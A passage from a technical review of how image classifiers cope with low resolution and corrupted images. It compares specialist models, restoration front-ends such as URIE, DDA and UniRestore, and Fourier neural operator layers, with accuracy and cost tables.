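$$\mu = \frac{N\mu_{\text{old}} + n\,\mu_{\text{new}}}{N+n} .$$

The number $N$ sets how much weight the old value gets. The update also depends on the mix of classes in the batch. A batch that contains only dogs has different average activations from the whole of ImageNet, even when the images are clean, and the update would correct for that difference as if corruption had caused it.

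Many newer networks, including ConvNeXt and standard vision transformers, can't use this remedy because they use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation from each input and stores neither. Of the four backbones Jeon and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the remedy could therefore help ResNet-18 and Inception-V3 but not ViT-B16 or ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### Can one training run cover both problems?

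Training can include both resizing and corruption, but good results on each problem separately don't show how a network handles them together. Accuracy in fog fell much further at 32 pixels than the separate losses would predict, so results from separate tests can't simply be multiplied to predict accuracy when the problems are combined. Tian and colleagues tested ResFormer on small images and on ImageNet-C, but didn't combine the two. Jeon and colleagues do test images that are both small and corrupted.

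The compute needed for combined training depends on how many versions of each image the network processes per step. Three sizes with three AugMix versions of each would require nine passes per image. Drawing one size and one set of alterations at random would require only one. ResFormer's result with one size per batch suggests that this could work with a small loss of accuracy at full resolution, although that experiment didn't include corruption training.

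Separate normalisation values are harder to extend to corruptions. Five sizes and 15 corruptions would already require 75 sets, and the software would have to select the right one for each image. The size of an input array is always known, but the type and strength of a corruption usually aren't. An image's original resolution can also be unknown. If someone has enlarged a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels before it reaches the classifier, a switchable network would select the values meant for sharp 224-pixel images, even though the enlarged image has no more detail than the original.

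## What do separate models or a restoration step cost?

An engineer has two alternatives to training one network to handle all conditions. In the first, a selector sends each image to a classifier trained for its size and corruption. In the second, a restoration network enlarges or cleans each image before a single classifier receives it.

| Design | Storage | Training | Computing per image |
|---|---|---|---|
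| Selector and K specialists | Selector and K classifiers | Selector and K classifiers | Selector and one classifier |
| K specialists, predictions averaged | K classifiers | K classifiers | K classifiers |
| One restorer, one classifier | Both networks | Restorer, sometimes also the classifier | Both networks |

Using a selector to choose among specialist models takes a lot of storage but adds little computation per image. A restoration model needs less storage, but it has to run on every image and sometimes takes much longer than the classifier.

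### How fast does the number of specialists grow?

Four input sizes (32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels) and 16 conditions (clean images and the 15 test corruptions of ImageNet-C) give 64 combinations. If each had its own ConvNeXt-Tiny with 28.59 million parameters, the 64 models would have 1.83 billion parameters in total and take up 7.3 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Training them from scratch would occupy one GPU for almost a year if each took 134 hours, as Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 did at 224 pixels.

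Corruptions can also occur together, for example when a camera shakes in fog. The 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, which raises the count to 4 × (1 + 15 + 105) = 484 specialists.

Specialist models that share their early layers need less storage. Each adapted version of a ResNet-50 adds about 2 million weights, so 64 versions would add 128 million. However, retraining only the last layers recovers little of the accuracy lost on small images, one of the cases where a specialist would be most useful.

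Restoration steps can be chained, so each additional resolution or corruption requires only one more module. Three enlargers and 15 cleaners, 18 modules in all, cover the same 64 combinations. But each module in a chain receives another module's output, or an image with a second defect, and may never have trained on such images.

### How accurate must the selector be?

Separate weights for each condition are useful only if the system knows which set to load. *All-in-One Image Restoration via Causal-Deconfounding Wavelet-Disentangled Prompt Network* (2026) identifies two main problems with separate restoration models: the user has to know the type and degree of the damage, and the models take up storage.

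A small classifier can estimate the type of damage in an image. *The Second LoViF 2026 Challenge on Real-World All-in-One Image Restoration* (2026) describes an entry that uses MobileNetV3, a compact network for phones, to distinguish five kinds of damage. Images that it confidently labels as blurred go to a specialized deblurring model, and a general restoration model handles the rest, which limits the harm from uncertain classifications.

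Yin and colleagues' results give an idea of how much harm a wrong choice does. In fog, their network with a high-pass filter was right on 64.6% of images, the one trained on noise on 47.4%, and the ordinary one on 57.2%. If a selector sends a share $e$ of foggy images to the noise network by mistake, and those images are no harder than the others, accuracy is

$$64.6 - (64.6-47.4)\,e .$$

This stays above 57.2% until $e$ reaches 43%, so even a mediocre selector would beat the ordinary network here. A corruption that no specialist was trained on is harder, because the selector then has no correct choice.

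### Two specialists without a selector

The frequency analysis of corruptions suggests dividing them into far fewer groups. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) uses one specialist model for high-frequency corruptions and one for low-frequency ones. Both process every image, and the system averages their predictions.

The two networks are ResNet-50s trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. The low-frequency specialist is trained further on images with altered contrast, and the high-frequency specialist on images with Gaussian noise and blur. The high-frequency specialist's training also penalises the total variation of its first layer's output, which is the sum of the absolute differences between horizontally or vertically adjacent values.

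The row 1, 0, 1, 0 has a variation of 3, while 1, 1, 0, 0 has a variation of 1. The penalty therefore favours filters that don't respond to rapid pixel-to-pixel changes such as noise.

| ResNet-50 system | Clean error, % | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| One network, AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| Two such networks, averaged | 24.0 | 51.9 |
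| High- and low-frequency specialists, averaged | 22.7 | 47.9 |

The pair improves on both clean and corrupted images, but the additional training images may contribute more than specialisation. In a smaller experiment with 100 classes, Saikia and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-18s by their average error on corrupted images. Two AugMix networks had an error of 39.1%. Training both on images with all the extra noise, blur and contrast changes reduced this to 29.0%. Dividing those changes between two specialists instead gave 28.4%, only 0.6 points lower, and adding the variation penalty reduced the error to 25.9%.

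Gaussian noise and contrast are also among ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions, so the mCE is better than it would be on unfamiliar corruptions. Results on real weather are therefore more informative. On objects cut out of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, the specialists' average error was 14.5%, versus 16.2% for two ordinary AugMix and DeepAugment networks. The system stores two networks and performs about 8.2 billion multiply-adds per 224-pixel image, twice as many as one ResNet-50.

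Training on altered contrast also improved accuracy in fog, whereas Yin and colleagues' training on random noise with fog's spectrum did not. This fits the suggestion that a network has to learn from faded images, not just from disturbances at the same frequencies as fog.

### Super-resolution in front of the classifier

Jeon and colleagues tested three super-resolution models, labelled DRPN, DRLN and OSRT, that enlarge images before ConvNeXt-Tiny classifies them. The models enlarge by fixed factors of eight for 28-pixel images, four for 56-pixel images and two for 112-pixel images. OSRT has no eightfold version. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, and "tuned" means the classifier also received further training.

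| Preparation of the image | Clean, 28 / 56 / 112 px | Fog, 28 / 56 / 112 px |
|---|---|---|
| Resize-and-feed | 27.5 / 60.7 / 75.0 | 8.2 / 27.2 / 48.5 |
| Resize-and-feed, tuned | 40.2 / 65.8 / 76.4 | 23.2 / 47.5 / 61.0 |
| DRPN | 40.7 / 68.2 / 79.4 | 0.7 / 1.0 / 1.3 |
| DRPN, tuned | 60.8 / 72.5 / 76.7 | 21.8 / 42.3 / 56.8 |
| DRLN | 0.3 / 25.1 / 71.8 | 0.2 / 6.5 / 33.5 |
| OSRT | – / 61.4 / 75.4 | – / 19.4 / 37.9 |
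| OSRT, tuned | – / 71.2 / 78.4 | – / 42.3 / 56.4 |

On clean 28-pixel images, DRPN raises the unchanged classifier's accuracy by 13.2 points. It adds edges and textures typical of the photographs it was trained on, which probably makes the images look more like the classifier's training images. It can't recover detail that the small images lack. DRPN also helps where small parts distinguish the classes. On 56-pixel images of aircraft, it raises accuracy from 27.3% to 59.6%.

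Further training of the classifier raises accuracy on 28-pixel images to 60.8%, about 20 points more than tuning without super-resolution. This comparison probably overstates DRPN's benefit. The classifier tuned without super-resolution was not trained on 28-pixel images, and it reaches 62.3% at 32 pixels, a resolution it was trained on. The classifier used with DRPN was presumably trained on enlarged 28-pixel images, since enlarging 28 pixels eightfold gives 224. Much of the 20-point gap may therefore come from training at the test size.

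DRPN's three versions have 23.21, 10.43 and 5.95 million parameters, or 39.59 million in total. With the classifier, the system stores 68.18 million parameters, 2.4 times as many as the classifier alone. If each version needs its own tuned classifier, and the original is kept for full-size images, the total rises to 154 million. PAC-FNO adds 3.65 million parameters to the same classifier for all sizes.

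Parameter count is a poor guide to running time. A layer of 3×3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, not counting biases. It performs 1.8 million multiply-adds on a 7×7 grid, the size of the last one in ResNet-50, but 1.85 billion on a full 224×224 grid, almost half as many as the whole of ResNet-50. Restoration networks often work on large grids because they have to produce an image, so even one with few parameters can take longer to run than the classifier.

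### Why does enlargement fail in fog?

In fog, all three super-resolution models give lower accuracy than simply resizing the image and feeding it to the classifier, unless the classifier is also tuned. Super-resolution training typically shrinks clean photographs $x$ with a fixed operation $D$ and adjusts the model $G$ until $G(Dx)$ is close to $x$. This teaches the model to reverse shrinking, but not to tell which patterns in a damaged image belong to the scene.

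Noise is the simplest example. If resizing reduces a fine wave to 72% of its strength, a network that corrects this has to multiply the wave by 1.39, which also amplifies any noise at that frequency by 39%.

This argument doesn't explain the fog results. An enlarger that multiplied each frequency by a constant would turn a faded small image into an equally faded large one, and so do no more damage than ordinary resizing. Real enlargers are nonlinear and may respond differently to faded edges, but DRPN's accuracy of 1.3% on foggy 112-pixel images is surprisingly low for a doubling in size. With the brightness corruption, DRPN scores 8.0% at 112 pixels, while resize-and-feed scores 67.8% and DRLN 56.1%. Brightening leaves most edges intact, so a processing error, such as a wrong range of pixel values, could have contributed. The published table does contain one clear mistake. For brightness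 at 224 pixels, where no image is enlarged, it lists the fog value of 58.4% for DRPN and DRLN instead of the unchanged classifier's 73.5%.

OSRT provides more credible evidence. It is slightly better than resize-and-feed on clean images but 7.8 points worse in fog at 56 pixels and 10.6 points worse at 112. This supports the conclusion that an enlarger trained on clean images can make corruption more harmful, though the effect is probably smaller than in DRPN's results.

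Tuning the classifier raises DRPN's accuracy on foggy 28-pixel images from 0.7% to 21.8%. The same tuning without super-resolution gives 23.2%, and accuracy is also higher by 5.2 points at 56 pixels and 4.2 points at 112 pixels. DRPN therefore adds storage and computation while lowering accuracy on foggy images.

### Restoration trained for recognition

A restorer can instead be trained directly to reduce the classifier's errors. Son, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *URIE*, place a small network $g$ in front of a trained ResNet-50 $f$. They keep $f$ fixed and train $g$ to minimise the classification loss $L(f(g(\tilde{x})),y)$ for a damaged image $\tilde{x}$ with label $y$, so the output of $g$ doesn't have to look good or match the clean photograph.

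URIE processes each image along two paths that normalise its features differently. One path uses the image's own statistics, which tends to remove differences in style or contrast, and the other uses batch normalisation. Learned weights mix the paths separately in each of 16 regions, so the network can treat a hazy background differently from a clear foreground.

The table gives ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy in per cent. OWAN is a restoration model from 2019.

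| In front of the classifier | Clean | 15 corruptions used in training | 4 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.5 | 40.6 | 49.1 |
| OWAN | 74.4 | 42.6 | 50.3 |
| URIE's network, trained to match clean pixels | 66.7 | 44.5 | 49.3 |
| URIE, trained for recognition | 72.9 | 55.1 | 56.5 |

The last two rows use the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from the training goal. The version trained on pixels had less than half the squared error of the version trained for recognition (0.158 against 0.331) but was about 10 points less accurate on the familiar corruptions. Placed in front of other classifiers without retraining, URIE added 11.9 points for ResNet-101 and 12.8 for the older VGG-16.

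The gain was 14.5 points on the corruptions used in training and 7.4 points on the four others. The smaller gain is a better guide to unfamiliar damage, but even it may be optimistic, since speckle noise and Gaussian blur resemble corruptions in the training set. On real hazy photographs, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.8%, but the pixel-trained version lowered it to 53.4%.

URIE lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points, so it raises average accuracy only if enough images are corrupted. If a share $p$ of images have corruptions absent from its training, the average gain is $7.4p - 1.6(1-p)$ points, which is positive when $p$ exceeds about 18%. For corruptions it was trained on, the threshold is 10%.

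URIE needs roughly 3 billion multiply-adds for a 224-pixel image, based on its listed layer sizes and assuming each path in a block has one convolution. This would add about 70% to ResNet-50's computation. OWAN needs about six times as much computation as URIE, and Son and colleagues estimate that training OWAN through the classifier would have taken 137 days on four GPUs.

### Cleaning with a diffusion model

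A restorer that trains only on clean images doesn't need a list of corruptions in advance. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Their method, DDA, first adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the damaged image $x_0$:

$$x_N = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_N}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_N$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the number of steps $N$ grows. Enough noise hides the corruption, and the model then removes both, but too much noise would also hide the object. DDA therefore compares blurred versions of the input and the new image at every step, and corrects the new image where they differ. It then averages the classifier's predictions on the original and cleaned images.

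At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7% and ConvNeXt-Tiny's from 39.3% to 44.2%. DiffPure, a simpler diffusion method designed to defend against adversarial attacks, lowered them to 16.8% and 28.8%. Without prediction averaging, DDA also did badly in fog and at low contrast. A likely reason is that its correction step preserves the input's coarse structure, which fog alters.

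Its benefit also depends on the corruption and the classifier. On ten further corruptions chosen to differ from ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points, but ConvNeXt-Tiny lost 0.9.

DDA took 13.5 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. At that speed, processing the 50,000 ImageNet validation images once would take almost eight days, and all 75 versions in ImageNet-C about 586 days. A faster sampling method cut the time to 2.4 seconds per image but also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 27.0%.

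Updating the classifier at test time takes less computation when many images arrive together, but it is less reliable. Updating ResNet-50's batch normalisation statistics gave 10.3% accuracy when all corruption types were mixed, worse than leaving the network unchanged. Tent, which adjusts a few parameters to make predictions more confident, raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy to 51.9% on mixed, shuffled batches of 64 images, but accuracy fell to 0.3% with one image at a time. DDA treats each image independently, so neither batch size nor order affects it.

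### Restorers from 2025 and 2026

All-in-one restorers handle several kinds of damage with one set of weights. *UniRestore* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds one on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It repairs the damaged image's internal features and then trains the part that produces the final image for several goals, including classification by a ResNet-50.

The comparison also includes PSNR, a common measure of image quality in decibels. It is $10\log_{10}(M^2/\mathrm{MSE})$, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference from the clean image.

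| Restorer | PSNR on DIV2K photographs, dB | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, % | ViT-B on ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, damaged images | – | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| URIE | 17.7 | 66.7 | 74.0 |
| NAFNet | 22.2 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| DiffBIR | 22.8 | 59.3 | 68.1 |
| DiffUIR | 23.8 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| PromptIR | 23.9 | 65.3 | 73.9 |
| UniRestore | 24.3 | 71.7 | 77.1 |
| None, clean images | – | 72.8 | 78.7 |

URIE has by far the lowest PSNR but the second-highest accuracy with both classifiers. Its PSNR is 6.2 decibels below PromptIR's, or about four times the squared error, yet both classifiers are slightly more accurate on its output. A new restorer's image-quality score is therefore weak evidence that it will help a classifier. For example, *Continuous Expert Assembly* (2026) reports gains of about 0.3 decibels with networks of 10 and 22 million parameters, but such gains could leave accuracy unchanged.

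UniRestore recovers 95% of the accuracy that ResNet-50 loses to image damage and 85% of what ViT-B loses. This test favours UniRestore, because the test images have the same 15 types of synthetic damage as the training images. On bird photographs from a dataset not used in training, it recovers about 82% for both classifiers, again with the same types of damage. Using UniRestore means storing and running the much larger Stable Diffusion model as well as the restorer's own 21.03 million tuned parameters.

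Stronger classifiers gain less from restoration. UniRestore adds 19.9 points for ResNet-50 and 9.4 for ViT-B, while DDA adds 11.0 for ResNet-50 and 4.9 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. These classifiers all date from 2022 or earlier, so more robust recent encoders probably gain even less.

Newer methods are considerably faster. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (2026) replaces the many diffusion steps with a single step that takes 0.22 seconds. It reaches 69.3% classification accuracy, 2.1 points above EDTR, an earlier restorer trained for recognition. *TaskTok* (2026) restores only the parts of an image's internal code that matter for the task. On images with several kinds of damage at once, it is more accurate than EDTR and runs 8.3 times faster.

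Restorers that don't use diffusion can take about as long. *M2Restore* (2025) needs 0.17 seconds for a 224×224 image on an RTX 3090. The LoViF entry with a selector needs 0.351 seconds on a V100, partly because it processes each image four times, once as it is and three times flipped. *ImIR* (2026) takes 14 seconds for an image of about one megapixel, which has 20 times as many pixels as a 224×224 image. The hardware and image sizes differ too much to rank these methods by speed. For comparison, a video camera that records 30 frames per second leaves only 0.033 seconds for each frame. M2Restore takes about five times that on the RTX 3090, and the classifier adds its own time.

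## How can one frequency-domain filter work at every image size?

A single frequency-domain filter can work at every image size if its weights apply to waves instead of pixels. A wave that completes four cycles across a photograph does so at any resolution high enough to represent it, so its weight always acts on structures of the same size in the scene. By contrast, Resolution Switchable Networks store separate normalisation values for each image size, and super-resolution models often need a separate version for each enlargement factor.

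In *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) used this principle to build a network layer called the Fourier neural operator (FNO). They designed it for equations from physics, for example to predict a fluid's flow from its earlier motion. The data are functions that a simulation samples on a coarse or fine grid, and Li and colleagues point out that an image is also a function sampled on a grid.

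### The layer, step by step

At each position $x$, a layer receives a vector $v_t(x)$ of $d$ numbers, one per channel. A small network at the start produces these channels from the raw input, such as three colour values, and another at the end turns them into the output. Each layer in between computes

$$v_{t+1}(x) = \sigma\Big(W v_t(x) + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R\cdot\mathcal{F}v_t\big)(x)\Big).$$

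The calculation has six steps:

1. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ gives the modes of each channel. Each has a whole number of cycles $k$ across the image in each direction, and a complex coefficient for its amplitude and phase.
2. The layer keeps the modes up to a chosen limit and sets the rest to zero.
3. For each mode it keeps, the layer multiplies the $d$ coefficients by $R(k)$, a $d \times d$ matrix of learned complex numbers. This can strengthen, weaken or shift a wave, and it mixes the channels.
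4. The inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into values on the grid.
5. A separate path multiplies the original vector $v_t(x)$ by a learned matrix $W$, which is the same at every position, and the layer adds the two results.
6. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Steps 1 to 4 are equivalent to a convolution whose kernel can be as wide as the image, so a single layer can relate distant parts of a picture. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) lists speed and this global reach as two of three advantages of working with frequencies. Directly applying a 224×224 kernel to an image of the same size takes 50,176², or about 2.5 billion, multiplications per channel. The fast Fourier transform takes a small multiple of $N \log_2 N$ operations for $N$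 positions, and here $N \log_2 N$ is about 0.8 million.

The number of weights depends on the mode limit and the number of channels, but not on the grid size. In their two-dimensional experiments, Li, Kovachki and colleagues used 32 channels and a limit of 12 cycles in each direction. A 25×25 grid can represent all these modes, and the same weights also work on a 421×421 grid.

The network can still produce detail finer than the mode limit, because the path through $W$ has no such limit and the nonlinear function creates new frequencies. In a fluid-flow example from Li, Kovachki and colleagues, removing all modes above 20 from the correct solution causes an error of about 2%, yet their network has an error of at most 1% with learned weights for only 12 modes. The path through $W$ also helps at the borders, because the Fourier transform treats a picture as if its right edge continued into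 its left edge.

### The same signal on 8 and on 16 samples

One row of samples is enough to compare weights for waves with weights for pixels. Let the signal be

$$f(x) = \cos(2\pi x) + \cos(4\pi x), \qquad 0 \le x < 1,$$

which is a wave of one cycle plus a wave of two cycles.

The pixel filter in this example is a mild blur with the kernel ¼, ½, ¼. It replaces each sample with half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. On $N$ samples, it multiplies a wave of $k$ cycles by

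$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi k}{N} = \cos^2\frac{\pi k}{N}.$$

With eight samples, the one-cycle wave keeps 85.4% of its strength and the two-cycle wave keeps 50%. The frequency filter uses these two factors as its weights, so both filters give the same result on eight samples.

| Position $x$ | Signal | Wave weights, 8 samples | Wave weights, 16 samples | Pixel kernel, 8 samples | Pixel kernel, 16 samples |
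|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 1/16 | 1.63 | – | 1.14 | – | 1.49 |
| 1/8 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 1/4 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| 3/8 | −0.71 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 1/2 | 0.00 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.11 |

With 16 samples, the frequency filter gives the same values as before and fills in the points between them. The pixel kernel gives different values, because its three samples now cover three sixteenths of the row instead of three eighths. It now keeps 85% of the two-cycle wave's strength instead of 50%.

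As the grid becomes finer, the pixel kernel's effect on this signal shrinks toward zero. With 64 samples, the two-cycle wave keeps 99% of its strength. A network of such kernels accepts any grid size, but that doesn't make it a neural operator. Li, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* that a neural operator converges to one fixed operation on the underlying function as the grid becomes finer.

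### Converting a pixel kernel into wave weights

Kabri, Roith and colleagues (2023), in *Resolution-Invariant Image Classification based on Fourier Neural Operators*, prove that the two kinds of filter are interchangeable as long as the grid stays the same. To convert a pixel kernel $\theta$, pad it with zeros to the size of the grid and take its Fourier transform:

$$\hat\theta_k = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\theta_j\,e^{-2\pi i kj/N}.$$

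On eight samples, the kernel ¼, ½, ¼ gives weights of 1, 0.854, 0.5, 0.146 and 0 to waves of zero to four cycles. The inverse transform turns wave weights back into a pixel kernel.

Using these five values for 16 samples and transforming back gives a kernel with 0.25 at its centre, then 0.21, 0.125 and 0.04 on either side, and values close to zero beyond. This is the original blur stretched over twice as many samples, with smaller values so that the sum stays at 1. Converting a kernel to wave weights can increase the number of weights. For example, the nine numbers in a 3×3 kernel become 784 wave weights on a 28×28 grid.

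The two forms also learn differently. Limiting the width of a pixel kernel makes the filter local, whereas limiting its frequency modes makes it smooth. Even when both forms have as many weights as the grid has positions, converting between them rescales the gradients. Kabri and colleagues note that equivalent training therefore requires adjusting the learning rate.

Grids with an even number of samples need special treatment at the Nyquist frequency. A real wave of $k$ cycles normally appears in the transform as a pair of coefficients, for $+k$ and $-k$. On eight samples, $+4$ and $-4$ produce the same values, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so the transform has only one coefficient for both. On 16 samples, they produce different values, and copying the coefficient to only one of them gives complex numbers such as 1, $i$, −1, $-i$, which can't be pixel values.

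Kabri and colleagues instead give half of the coefficient to each frequency, which yields the real wave 1, 0, −1, 0. To filter on an even grid, they extend both the image and the weights to the next odd size in this way, multiply them there, and return to the original size. In one dimension, this halves the effect of the Nyquist weight, because half the weight times half the image coefficient is a quarter of their full product at each frequency, and the two quarters add up to a half. Converting a pixel kernel to frequency weights therefore requires doubling the Nyquist weight. In the blur example that weight is zero, so nothing changes.

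### Filtering and resizing in either order

With this treatment of even grids, Kabri and colleagues prove that a frequency filter commutes with trigonometric interpolation, which can also shrink an image by removing modes from it. Let $K$ be a filter with $M$ modes per dimension, and let $I_{N\to L}$ resize an image $v$ from $N$ to $L$ samples per side. Then

$$K\big(I_{N\to L}\,v\big) = I_{N\to L}\big(K\,v\big) \qquad \text{if } N \ge M \text{ and } L \ge M .$$

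The proof compares Fourier coefficients. On both sides, the coefficient is $\hat\theta_k\hat v_k$ for every mode in the filter and zero for every other mode. The table of 8 and 16 samples is an example of this result with $N = 8$ and $L = 16$.

The result holds only if the resizing is trigonometric, because bilinear and bicubic interpolation distort the spectrum, and if both grids have at least as many modes as the filter. For a 32-pixel image and a 224-pixel image to give matching results, the filter can use waves of at most about 16 cycles across the image. The result doesn't cover filters that use the finer detail in the large image, including the layer in PAC-FNO, which keeps all modes.

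The result also covers only the linear convolution. The pointwise matrix $W$ commutes with resizing too, because it acts the same way at every position, and so does averaging over the whole image, which keeps only the mode of zero cycles. The nonlinear function doesn't commute with resizing, because it creates frequencies that a coarse grid can't represent. The theorem therefore guarantees equal treatment of different sizes within one linear step, but not for a whole network.

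### Does the filter help a classifier?

Kabri and colleagues tested complete networks on two datasets. One was FashionMNIST, which contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, all greyscale and 28×28 pixels. They trained a small convolutional network with two convolution layers, an averaging step and a linear classifier.

They first examined how many modes such a network needs. Accuracy hardly depended on the width of the pixel kernels. When they converted the trained kernels to frequency-domain weights, accuracy fell as they removed modes. Training a frequency-domain network with few modes from the start almost closed the gap. Smooth filters can therefore be enough for this task, although ordinary training doesn't find them.

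To test other image sizes, they resized the test images and compared three ways of using a network with 5×5 kernels:

- run the unchanged network on the resized image;
- convert the kernels to wave weights and run them on the resized image;
- return the image to the training size by interpolation and run the unchanged network.

The unchanged network was most accurate at its training size and lost accuracy quickly at others. The converted network adapted well and lost only a little accuracy on larger images. Trigonometric interpolation of the input did best.

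The other test used a ResNet-18 on Birds500, with 76,262 training images and 2,250 test images of 450 bird species. The photographs are 224×224 pixels, but Kabri and colleagues trained at 112×112. They also used trigonometric downsampling in place of the network's usual steps for halving its grid. The frequency version again lost only a little accuracy above 112 pixels, but it did worse below 112, unlike on FashionMNIST.

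They attribute this to how the network shrinks its grid. ResNet-18 reduces a 112-pixel image to a grid about four positions wide, and a 56-pixel image to one about two wide. A kernel converted at the training size can have more modes than such a small grid, which violates the theorem's condition. The FashionMNIST network keeps the full grid through both its convolution layers.

On both datasets, resizing the input with trigonometric interpolation and leaving the network unchanged worked better than every alternative tested. This weakens the case for changing the architecture. For the linear part of a layer, the theorem implies that enlarging an image and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering it at its original size and then enlarging the output. Kabri and colleagues describe interpolation before a convolution as an FNO layer with a fixed output size. Resizing also keeps everything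 else as it was in training, including the grid on which the nonlinear functions act and the number of positions the network averages. The modified network changes all of these to obtain an equality that resizing already provides.

A frequency-domain network can still have other advantages. It can process a 28-pixel image without enlarging it to 224 pixels, which would multiply the number of pixels by 64. It might also outperform resizing if it were trained at several sizes, but Kabri and colleagues trained each network at only one and didn't test corrupted images. Their result still means that a new module should outperform careful resizing before anyone credits its success to resolution invariance. Jeon and colleagues didn't include trigonometric interpolation among the five enlargement methods they compared on ConvNeXt-Tiny, although bicubic, the best of the five, is fairly close to it.

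### Global filter networks

Researchers have adapted the basic layer for images, mainly to reduce its cost. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Global Filter Networks for Image Classification*, use a frequency filter in place of attention in a vision transformer. In this network, GFNet, each patch becomes a token of $d$ numbers. A global filter layer transforms the grid of tokens, multiplies each coefficient by one learned complex number, and transforms back:

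$$x \leftarrow \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[K \odot \mathcal{F}[x]\big].$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. For each mode, FNO has a $d \times d$ matrix, while GFNet has only $d$ numbers, one per channel. GFNet's filter therefore doesn't mix channels, so a small network after each filter mixes them at every position separately.

FNO assigns each weight to a number of cycles per image. In GFNet, Rao and colleagues instead assign each weight to a number of cycles per pixel, and interpolate between the learned values when the grid grows. In the example with eight samples, the two-cycle wave completes a quarter of a cycle per sample and has the weight 0.5. With 16 samples, the same wave completes only an eighth of a cycle per sample, so it gets the weight 0.854 that previously belonged to the one-cycle wave, exactly as it does with the pixel kernel. A filter that works entirely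 in the frequency domain can therefore still change its effect with image size.

The right rule depends on how the image changed. If a camera samples the same scene more finely, objects span more pixels, and weights assigned by cycles per image treat them as before. If someone places a photograph on a larger black canvas, objects keep their size in pixels, so weights should be assigned by cycles per pixel. An FNO, which uses cycles per image, would treat the objects as if they had shrunk.

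Rao and colleagues combined interpolation with 30 epochs of fine-tuning to move GFNet from 224 to 384 pixels, which raised the accuracy of the small version, GFNet-S, from 80.0% to 81.7%. This shows that the network adapts easily to a larger size, but because it was fine-tuned at that size, the result doesn't measure accuracy at an unseen resolution.

Their other comparisons suggest that global reach alone adds little accuracy. At 224 pixels, a network reached 78.6% with global filters and 78.2% with ordinary 7×7 kernels. On ImageNet-C, GFNet-S had a mean corruption error of 53.8, compared with 54.6 for DeiT-S, a transformer that is similar in size and compute. A frequency filter thus gives almost no extra protection against corruptions when the training is otherwise similar.

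### Adaptive Fourier neural operators

*Adaptive Fourier Neural Operators* (AFNO; Guibas, Mardani and colleagues, 2021) also replaces attention in a transformer, but lets channels interact inside the frequency domain. AFNO changes FNO in three ways.

It divides the $d$ channels into $k$ blocks and mixes them only within each block. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) attributes this design to the computation needed to mix all channels, which grows with the square of their number. With 384 channels and eight blocks, a matrix of 147,456 weights becomes eight 48×48 matrices with 18,432 weights in total.

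AFNO also uses the same weights for every mode. If $z$ is the vector of coefficients for one mode, a small two-layer network computes

$$\tilde z = S_\lambda\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

The third change is soft-thresholding, written $S_\lambda$. It sets values with magnitude below $\lambda$ to zero and moves the rest towards zero by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a value of 0.05 becomes 0. Thresholding can therefore remove many of a photograph's weak high-frequency coefficients. The coefficients it removes depend on the image, whereas FNO always removes the same high frequencies.

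Because AFNO shares its weights across modes, it needs nonlinear functions to combine information from different positions. Multiplying every mode by the same matrix is equivalent to multiplying the vector at every position by that matrix, so a purely linear version would process each position separately. All the mixing between positions comes from ReLU and the threshold, whose effects depend on the size of each coefficient.

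AFNO's fixed threshold makes other image sizes harder to handle, even though the number of weights doesn't depend on the grid. With the common scaling of the Fourier transform that preserves total energy, doubling the height and width of the grid doubles every coefficient, so the same threshold removes less. AFNO would need a differently scaled transform to treat both sizes alike. Guibas and colleagues state that FNO can run directly at a new resolution, but their main experiments don't test AFNO at an unseen one.

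### What the mixing layers cost

Guibas and colleagues give a complexity formula for each layer, where $N$ is the number of tokens. The table applies these formulas to 384 channels, with eight blocks for AFNO, and gives the results in millions. A 14×14 grid corresponds to 16-pixel patches in a 224-pixel image, and a 56×56 grid to 4-pixel patches.

| Layer | Operations | 14×14 | 56×56 | Weights at 14×14 | Weights at 56×56 |
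|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $N^2d + 3Nd^2$ | 101 | 5,164 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| FNO with all modes | $Nd^2 + Nd\log N$ | 29 | 476 | 28.9 | 462 |
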